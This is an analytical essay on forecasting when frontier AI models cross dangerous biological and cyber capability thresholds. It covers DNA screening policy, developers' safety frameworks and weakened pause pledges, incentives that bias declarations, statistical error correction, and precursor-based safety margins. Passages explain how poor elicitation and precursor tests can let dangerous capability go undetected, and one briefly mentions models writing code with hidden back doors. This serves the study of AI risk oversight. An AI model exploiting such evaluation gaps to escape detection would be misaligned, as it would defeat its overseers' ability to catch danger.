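Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs physical genetic material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier screens an order by comparing each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking the customer, then fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening compulsory.

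The United States has greatly tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA, but they don't cover most private buyers. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The machines must block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

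Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply with the policy, and a future administration could revise it. The standards agency that must test the screening software can do so only if it has the money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier.

A forecaster who counted on the American policy would also have expected it too early. The White House issued it 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and it won't be in full force until October 2027, about 26 months after that deadline. At three doublings a year, models would advance by 6.5 doublings in those 26 months. Forecasting when a danger will arrive can therefore require forecasting when governments will act.

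Other countries are further from requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. In August 2026, Britain had only guidance from 2024 and was considering a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so ChinaTalk argues that an American rule would leave a gap if buyers could order from more permissive countries. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States.

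The conditions behind the 0.4% estimate don't hold. Screening isn't compulsory across the major economies, and developers such as Moonshot AI publish capable models that anyone can download. If AI reached the ability in the experts' scenario today, then by their own reasoning 0.4% would be too low.

### The same progress can weaken the defence

Screening may also become less effective. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because researchers can now assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA. They also think many current screening methods may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is a nonprofit that promotes screening, yet it accepts that screening could become less robust than it had hoped. It is responding with methods for shorter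 sequences and better detection software.

If AI progress weakens the defence, $m$ depends on $r$. Suppose the danger level falls by a third of a doubling each time models gain one. If models gain three doublings a year, the danger level falls by one a year, and models cross it in 12 months. If they gain four a year, they cross it in 9 months, because capability rises faster and the danger level falls faster. A forecaster who assumed a fixed danger level would have predicted 16 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster.

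AI can strengthen defences too. In October 2026, the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to protect the country against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). It is too early to know how much such defensive uses will raise the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous.

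For 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Protection would be weaker against someone who knows which suppliers are lax, so the group also wants to keep that information unclear.

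### Hacking moves in both directions

When defenders fix software flaws before attackers can use them, a model must be more capable to be dangerous for hacking. Early access to strong models can help defenders do this. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its biological filters, and OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards. A developer could use such arrangements to let security teams search their own software for flaws before criminals have an equally good model.

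The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly defenders fix flaws. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4 to 7 months in hacking, so suppose defenders have that long before anyone can download an equivalent model, and that they fix a constant share of the flaws each month. The table shows how many of the flaws the model can find remain unfixed when the head start ends.

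| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | under 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

With a three-month repair time, shortening the head start from 8 months to 5.5 would raise the share of flaws still open from 16% to 28%. The open-weight lag has shrunk by roughly that much since 2025. Faster patching could offset this, but a fix protects only the users who install it. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes users who update slowly easier targets.

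Cheaper computing lowers the danger level because attackers can afford more attempts. AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85 an attempt with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so a criminal with $10,000 could make 117 attempts with the first or 217 with the second. For an even chance of at least one success, the model must succeed on 0.6% of attempts at $85, but only 0.3% at $46.

In the simple success curve used earlier, a model's odds of success on a task rise in proportion to its time horizon. When success is rare, halving the price of an attempt roughly halves the odds an attacker needs, which lowers the dangerous time horizon by one doubling. The fall from $85 to $46 therefore lowers it by about 0.9 doublings, or three and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The actual drop would be smaller because GLM-5.2 didn't get as far as Opus 4.6.

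The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, but each failure may reveal the attacker to alert defenders. A defence that halves the odds of success per attempt doubles the dangerous horizon. If prices halved each year and defenders also halved attackers' odds each year, the threshold would not change. Both rates are guesses, so a forecaster can't yet tell whether the danger level in hacking is rising or falling overall.

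### Measuring risk against what is already available

A developer's obligations can also change when rivals release dangerous models. Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

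The clause changes what follows from crossing the capability threshold, but not the threshold itself. A forecaster could correctly predict when an OpenAI model reaches High and still be wrong about the safeguards the model will have.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped commitments that had applied whatever other companies did, because a company that paused alone could lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

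There is a good case for considering what is already available when judging how dangerous a model is. If criminals can download a model that gives them the same help, blocking that help in another company's product prevents little harm. In hacking, it may even increase harm, since the filters would mostly hinder defenders who use the product. A single release should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists.

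But marginal risk can stay small at every step while the total grows. Suppose several developers take turns releasing models, each giving twice the uplift of the best one already available, and a developer considers anything above a fourfold uplift dangerous.

| Release | Uplift compared with a fixed baseline | Uplift compared with the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
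| 3 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 2 times |

The third release exceeds the limit when measured against a fixed baseline, but no release ever does if each developer compares its own with its rivals'. OpenAI's definition of High avoids this drift by counting the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The drift can still occur when the two companies choose safeguards, because both take rivals into account.

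A shared baseline can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the annual risk is 0.4% if both have strong safeguards and 1.25% if either lacks them. When the first company drops its safeguards, the risk rises by 0.85 percentage points. The second can then drop its own without adding any risk. Neither can now reduce the risk by acting alone, so both can truthfully claim that their marginal risk is zero.

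OpenAI's conditions would prevent the second company from matching the first, because they require it to stay more protective. They offer less protection when a rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could then lower its own far and still be more protective. The test for a "meaningful" increase in risk also applies to each adjustment separately. If OpenAI treated anything up to 10% as not meaningful, ten successive 10% increases would raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level.

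Fortune (2025) reported that some of the criticism of OpenAI's new framework focused on the sentence that allows the company to adjust its requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, raises a similar worry that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep.

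People also disagree about whether the commitments have always depended on what rivals do. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes that the company had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. A commenter on the post cites an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read an unstated exception based on rivals' behaviour into that promise.

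Marginal risk is a sensible measure of the effect of one release, but the wrong one for forecasting how much danger the world faces. That forecast needs a fixed baseline and a separate estimate of current defences. A developer may also need a fixed baseline to notice when it and its rivals have all shifted in the same direction.

Rivals' conduct can also raise standards. Some of Anthropic's commitments take effect if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its stricter recommendations for the industry. The level of security it recommends depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, so it would fall if more of them joined one and rise if a more capable group stayed outside.

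## Who gains from an early or a late forecast?

Almost everyone who forecasts a threshold, or supplies evidence for the forecast, can gain from an early or a late date. Developers have the clearest reason to prefer a late one, because crossing a threshold brings safeguards and delays that cost money. But they can also profit from the impression that a threshold is close, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Developers have declared some crossings at their own expense, but they have also dropped promises that made crossings expensive.

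### What each party stands to gain

These entries are inferences from each party's position.

| Party | Reason to favour an early date | Reason to favour a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Attention, investment, recruits | Cost of safeguards, delays, government restrictions |
| Evaluators | Demand for their tests | Continued access to developers' models |
| Safety advocates | Support for regulation | Loss of credibility if a warning proves false |
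| Sceptics | Little | Reputation for doubting rapid progress |
| Investors | Higher valuations for AI companies | Fear of pauses and new rules |
| Governments | A case for funding defences | Reluctance to slow down national companies |
| Forecasters | Attention for a striking prediction | Safety in a late consensus |

Government restrictions hurt AI companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. But a reputation for caution can help a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of one of the company's responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

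Evaluators' ties to developers can stay hidden. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. This made o3's score on the benchmark harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

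Companies that build tests may also spend too little on keeping them valid. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a private test maker captures only part of a good test's value to society. In a simple version of their model, where value grows with the square root of spending, a company that captures half the value spends a quarter of the ideal amount. Their evidence that expert test writers are scarce comes from micro1, a platform with a commercial interest in expert labour.

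Forecasters face a different temptation. Suppose ten of them believe an event has a 30% chance of happening, and only the most accurate will get any attention. If all ten report 30%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one reports 0% instead, that forecaster wins if the event doesn't happen, which they all think is 70% likely. Forecasters who fear being wrong alone have the opposite incentive, to copy the consensus. If everyone does that, they all make the same mistakes.

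### How the cost of a declaration moves its date

The cost of safeguards can delay a developer's declaration without anyone lying. Suppose failing to declare a crossing would cost a company $10 billion in damages and lost trust, and the required safeguards cost $1 billion. Declaring is worthwhile once the company sees a 10% chance that its model is over the threshold. If the safeguards cost $5 billion, declaring is worthwhile only once that chance reaches 50%. With METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a four-month doubling time and the 160-hour threshold, the more expensive safeguards would push the declaration back from about 15 months away to about 20.

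Competition can add to the delay. Bova and colleagues argue that racing developers may invest too little in tests or fail to act on the results. In their model, halving the rate at which tests detect danger doubles the average delay before testers notice a threshold crossing. In the example, a delay of one doubling time would become two, adding four months. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much competition has affected any real company.

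### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's implied pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. He also felt that the company's risk assessment was under "distortive pressures". GovAI explains that declaring that a threshold had been reached could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not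 to declare it.

Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

A critic could say that Anthropic removed a demanding promise shortly before it would have had to keep it. A defender could reply that the company had removed a reason to bias its own assessments. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that its AI-research threshold had been met, which gives the defender some support. But the declaration was weaker evidence of candour than it would have been under the old policy, which would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to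 acceptable levels once a model could automate entry-level research. The February version committed the company only to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap.

### Crossings declared at a cost

The strongest evidence that companies aren't simply biased towards late forecasts is Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4. When the company activated stricter protections in May 2025, it had to coordinate work across many departments and deal with customers whose harmless requests its filters blocked. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and he was unsure whether the effort had been worth it. OpenAI also disrupted its own work when it treated Astra as possibly Critical and paused some internal activities.

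Anthropic's declaration of 10 November 2026 is harder to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* dates the company's stock market debut to 19 November, nine days later. Telling investors that AI was speeding up research may have advertised the company's lead, and may also have protected it from later accusations by shareholders that it had hidden a risk. Both are reasons to declare early, whatever the models can do.

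Anthropic's conduct after its stock market debut was more costly. On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to training and a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and acknowledged "costly delays". Scripps News reports that the company's valuation had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, so Anthropic was under pressure from investors when it made the announcement.

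Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. But he argues that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes outside pressure forces it to act. A forecaster therefore has to judge each declaration separately.

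### How well developers justify their judgements

Stelling and colleagues, who work on AI risk management at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied whichever competitor did best on each criterion.

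| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The low scores for analysing risk may partly reflect how immature the science is, since even the combined best practices reach only 39%. Weak governance is harder to excuse this way, because companies can copy practices from other industries and from each other. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, so outsiders have little to check a verdict against.

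The study scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The law can also encourage vague promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a loosely worded promise is harder to violate.

The Future of Life Institute also graded the testing that companies actually do. In July 2026, its seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The institute has a stake too, as it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute's index also gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence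 and for answering the institute's own survey, so the overall grade partly measures cooperation and agreement with the institute. Still, Anthropic came first in both studies.

### Telling motive from honest error

The clearest test of whether self-interest affects forecasts would be to ask developers' staff and outsiders the same question on the same day. No published survey appears to have done this for a dangerous capability threshold. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, while the median in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047. This comparison can't isolate the effect of self-interest, because the definitions differ and changing the wording alone can move survey answers by 10 to 15 years. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to found or join an AI company.

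Even if two groups gave different forecasts on the same question, that wouldn't prove that their interests caused the difference. Virologists and superforecasters gave very different forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial, though neither group had an obvious interest in a high or low number. To test for that influence, a survey would have to compare people with similar expertise and different employers. Former staff would be a useful third group, because they have inside knowledge but may have less at stake.

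Another test is whether a party's errors tend to serve its interests. Suppose a company keeps giving a 10% chance to events whose real chance is 30%. With about 25 independent forecasts, an outsider would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Dangerous capability thresholds have produced far fewer results than that. An outsider also can't tell from the record whether the company believes its 10% or privately thinks 30%. Comparing private and public statements can help, as when METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration described in the private one.

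A company can also check some answers more strictly than others. Anthropic followed up only on the survey answers that implied danger, so it could correct only the mistakes that overstated it. Suppose 30 of 100 employees believe, on reflection, that a model is over a threshold and 70 believe it isn't, but 20% of each group misread the question and answer the opposite. At first 38 say yes, including 14 who misread the question. If the company questions only those 38, the 14 change their answers and the count falls to 24. Questioning everyone would have given the true figure of 30. This bias arises even if every interviewer and employee is honest.

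An unequal standard of evidence doesn't always favor the company. A precautionary designation, for example, requires more evidence to clear a model than to restrict it, which usually works against the developer's commercial interest.

Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 29 months to February 2026 and four more times by July. Two of the first four revisions came in May 2025 and February 2026, when the company was dealing with a model at or near a threshold. This timing may be a sign of self-interest, but a company is also most likely to find flaws in a policy when it has to use it.

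### Forecasts that change what they predict

A good warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 40% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year if nobody acts, and 10% if a government strengthens its defences. The government strengthens its defences in response. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. With the risk now at 10%, the 40% warning has an expected score of 0.18, while a complacent forecaster who had said 10% would have an expected score of 0.09.

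The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both probabilities with their conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask for forecasts tied to particular policy choices. But only one of the conditions comes true, so if governments act on every convincing warning, nobody learns whether the 40% was right.

This problem affects forecasts of ability less than forecasts of harm, because a filter doesn't make the underlying model less able. But a delay in training does affect forecasts of ability. If a forecaster expected Anthropic's next model to cross a threshold in March 2027, the six-week delay could move the crossing to mid-April, even though the forecaster was right about the pace of research.

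Forecasts can also speed up what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry used it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon may similarly attract money and talent to the companies building it.

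An early forecast doesn't always lead to earlier safeguards. Anthropic's leaders expected the company might reach its higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky doubted it could build the matching defences by then, which was one of his reasons for abandoning the implied pledge to pause.

### What the remedies can do

Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Wide access would reveal internal models and staff forecasts that outsiders can't otherwise see, but the public might still not see the evidence, as the redactions in METR's November report showed. Under its February policy, Anthropic also chooses its own external reviewers, though it promises they will have no major conflicts of interest. GovAI notes that the policy requires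 their review only in narrow circumstances. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Public funding would reduce reviewers' dependence on the company, and Esposito and Zhang recommend it for independently controlled pools of test questions that are kept secret and regularly renewed.

Registering forecasts in advance prevents people from rewriting them afterwards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a partial example. In February, the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" of success. It marked the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. But nobody can score "moderate confidence", which might mean 50% or 75%. Anthropic also chose the goal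 and judged the result, and a company can build a perfect record by choosing goals it expects to meet.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty on average, but they penalise small misreports only slightly. If someone believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$, the expected penalty rises by $(q-p)^2$. A person who believes 30% and reports 10% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. Anyone with money or access at stake might accept that. Scores work best when forecasters have no larger outside interest and answer many questions, and when organisers pay them for accuracy instead of giving one prize to the winner.

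Disclosure would have let readers know earlier that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. But disclosure shows only the direction in which a forecast might be biased, not by how much, so readers may discount a sound forecast too heavily or a biased one too little. Disclosures should cover shareholdings as well as employers and funders. Since Anthropic's stock market debut, the staff whose opinions help decide whether the company has crossed a threshold may own shares whose price depends on the answer.

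## Which errors can be corrected, and which cannot?

Forecasters can correct an error when they know which way it shifts the forecast date and by how much. If they know only the direction, they can move the date by a rough amount and widen the range around it. If they know neither, they can only widen the range. Other errors come from events nobody has foreseen, such as a new training method.

### Sorting the errors

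Few of the remedies have a published price, so most of the costs below are descriptions.

| What forecasters know | Error | Effect on the date | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and size | Token budget too small in hacking tests | Too late, by about a year on AISI's tasks | Test again with larger budgets | Up to $60 a run, for each new generation of models |
| Direction and size | Old uplift study | Too late, by the age of the evidence | Count from the tested model's release | Almost nothing |
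| Direction only | Unreleased models left out | Too late | Developers disclose internal results | Loss of commercial secrets |
| Direction only | Written tests used to predict novices' laboratory work | Too early | Repeat the laboratory trial | $1.9 million and over a year for the first one |
| Direction only | Practice networks without defenders | Too early for well-defended targets | Test with and without defenders | Building and staffing a defended network |
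| Neither | Maxed-out or replaced test | Either | Build longer tasks and run old models on them | Many hours of skilled people's time |
| Neither | Reworded threshold or new standard of proof | Either | Quote the clause and name a judge | Developer may stop using that clause |
| Neither | Changing defences | Either | Forecast the defences too | A second uncertain forecast |
| Neither | Self-interest | Either | Ask insiders and outsiders the same question | Companies must cooperate |
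| Not foreseeable | New training method | Usually too late | Give it a probability and watch for early signs | A range that may be too wide for planning |

Research can move an error up the table by making it easier to correct. Before Active Site's trial, nobody had good evidence of whether virology questions overstated or understated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The trial showed the direction of the error. An error can also move down the table, as the elicitation gap in hacking does whenever it grows larger than the last correction allowed for.

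Better definitions would make thresholds clearer, but they would not remove the uncertainty about harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often not stating whether a threshold refers to the model alone or to an attacker using it, or whether that attacker is a novice or an expert. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common thresholds for misuse, derived from expected harm. These would make forecasts comparable, but the paper accepts that important numbers for hacking are still uncertain, and that biology lacks estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

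### Bias, missing information and noise

Averaging many forecasts removes some errors and leaves others untouched. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a statistical model called BIN, short for bias, information (how much of the relevant evidence the forecaster uses) and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome).

An event happens in the model if the sum of all relevant signals, $Z^*$, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that sum, $Z$. The definitions are then

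$$\text{bias} = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \quad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \quad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z)-\text{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks forecasters for the probability of two heads. The table adds each forecaster's average Brier score (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
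| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster does worse than the one who knows nothing, even though the average forecast of both is 25%, which is correct.

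Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people predicted events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. Judging from forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by about half. Removing all bias would have cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information. Training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all reduced noise, but only teamwork clearly reduced bias.

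Threshold forecasts probably contain a lot of noise too. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Averaging their forecasts would help reduce this noise. But in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

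Suppose ten forecasters rely on the same poorly elicited test, which makes all their forecasts 10 months too late, and each forecast also has a personal error of about 8 months in a random direction. A single forecast is then typically off by about 13 months. Averaging all ten reduces the random error to about 2.5 months, but the average is still off by about 10 months.

Bias is likely to matter more for threshold forecasts than it did in the tournament. The tournament questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed stayed open for at most 180 days, and reducing bias helped more when forecasters predicted further ahead. The questions also covered unrelated subjects, whereas most threshold forecasts depend on the same few tests. If a model scores too high on one of those tests by chance, every forecast based on that score shifts in the same direction, so noise in the measurement becomes an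 error that all the forecasters share.

A forecaster also cannot assume that threshold forecasts are biased in the same direction as the tournament's. Most groups in the tournament gave too much probability to change, whereas forecasts of AI test scores have more often predicted gains too late. Estimating the bias in threshold forecasts directly would take many resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 for each comparison, and they say it is arguably impossible to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event.

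### A worked correction

Suppose a forecast puts a threshold 24 months away, and testers then find that poor elicitation has made it 10 months too late. The corrected forecast is 14 months. Three uncertainties remain: 3 months because the testers' estimate of the elicitation gap is imprecise, 6 months from the trend and 5 months from the definition of the threshold. If the three are independent, they combine as

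$$\sqrt{3^2+6^2+5^2} = \sqrt{70} \approx 8.4 \text{ months}$$

Before the correction, the typical error was $\sqrt{10^2+70}$, or about 13 months, so the correction removes about a third of it.

Adding the squares is only right if the errors are uncorrelated. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the number under the root becomes $70+126\rho$. The last column of the table assumes the errors are normally distributed.

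| Correlation between the errors | Combined uncertainty | Chance that models have already crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 months | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 months | 11% |
| 1 | 14 months | 16% |

The corrected date is 14 months away in every row, but the chance that the dangerous capability already exists triples across the rows. A growing elicitation gap distorts both the starting level and the trend, so the errors in the two are plausibly positively correlated.

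Errors can also partly cancel. If AI progresses faster than expected, a developer may raise its threshold, which delays the official crossing. With a correlation of −0.5 between the trend and definition errors, and none between the others, the combined uncertainty falls to 6.3 months. Forecasts of the developer's declaration would then be more accurate, but raising the threshold would not delay the ability itself.

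By the same arithmetic, more work on the trend would help more than more work on elicitation. Eliminating the remaining elicitation uncertainty would reduce the total uncertainty only from 8.4 months to 7.8, while halving the uncertainty in the trend would reduce it to 6.6. A forecaster also has to avoid making the same correction twice. If the trend already comes from tests with large token budgets, subtracting another 10 months makes the forecast 10 months too early.

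### Why not move every forecast earlier?

Given that record, a forecaster might be tempted to subtract the average past error from every new date, since this requires no knowledge of what caused the misses.

Suppose six past forecasts were 12 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the misses were independent, the average would be uncertain by about 5 months. But the misses are probably related. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters and companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same way. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the six provide about as much information as 1.7 independent cases, and the uncertainty grows to about 9 months.

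The forecaster should then correct by much less. Suppose that, before seeing the record, the forecaster thought a bias was equally likely in either direction and would typically be about 6 months. Combining that view with the record gives a correction of less than 4 months, rather than 12.

Forecasters may also have already corrected for past errors. If they learned from a 12-month error and moved their dates 9 months earlier, moving the dates another 12 months earlier would make them 9 months too early. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey, the median date for the full automation of human labour moved 48 years earlier between two rounds. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his own date later, from about 2027 to about 2030, so the same shift can't be right for both his forecast and the survey's.

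The shortcut would also have made some forecasts worse, such as those about the novices in Active Site's trial. It makes more sense to correct for causes of error found in the current forecast, such as a small token budget or an old model. A forecaster who finds none should barely change the date and widen the range.

### Watching for precursor abilities

A developer can try to avoid relying on a forecast date. It picks a precursor, an easier ability that models should acquire before the dangerous one, and tests for it regularly. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes it can continue safely until the next test. If a model has the precursor, the developer stops or adds safeguards. The distance between the precursor and the dangerous ability is the safety margin. Google's alert threshold and the margin in Anthropic's first policy are versions of this plan.

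The margin has to cover the time between tests, the time it takes to build safeguards, and any ability that the tests miss. Measured in doublings, the smallest safe margin is

$$k = g + \frac{\tau + S}{D}$$

where $g$ is the elicitation gap in doublings, $\tau$ the months between tests, $S$ the months needed for safeguards and $D$ the doubling time. The table assumes a test every 3 months, 6 months to build safeguards, and the 160-hour threshold from earlier examples.

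| Elicitation gap | Doubling time | Margin in doublings | Measured horizon that should raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2.3 | 34 hours |
| Sixfold | 4 months | 4.8 | 5.6 hours |
| None | 2 months | 4.5 | 7 hours |
| Sixfold | 2 months | 7.1 | 1.2 hours |

A developer that wants to be safe in every row has to raise the alarm at 1.2 hours, a level that OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025. If the elicitation gap is really zero and the doubling time is four months, that alarm comes 28 months before the danger, when 9 would have been enough. The developer then pays for safeguards for much longer than necessary, and its staff may stop taking the alarm seriously.

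A wide margin doesn't help if the precursor is the wrong one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways that relying on a precursor can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that models gain both between two tests. Or the dangerous ability may appear without the precursor, or at the same time as it because one improvement in training or elicitation raised both.

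Poor elicitation is a serious problem for this plan because the developer treats a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what a developer has to assume. The developer's list of ways that AI could cause harm must be complete, and its tests must actually measure the precursors. The precursors must be necessary for the danger, and the gap between the two must be large enough. The developer must also track everything that makes models better and have a reliable way to predict future ability from those inputs. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are predictable. For example, a model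 will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can currently justify the assumptions rigorously, and they want regulators to halt development when a developer's justification is inadequate.

That standard is stricter than a forecaster needs, since a warning that usually works is still useful. The order held for OpenAI's two cyber levels. OpenAI first treated a model as High six months before it found that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. This gave OpenAI some warning, but it still had to pause work. We can't tell from one pair of dates how often the order will hold.

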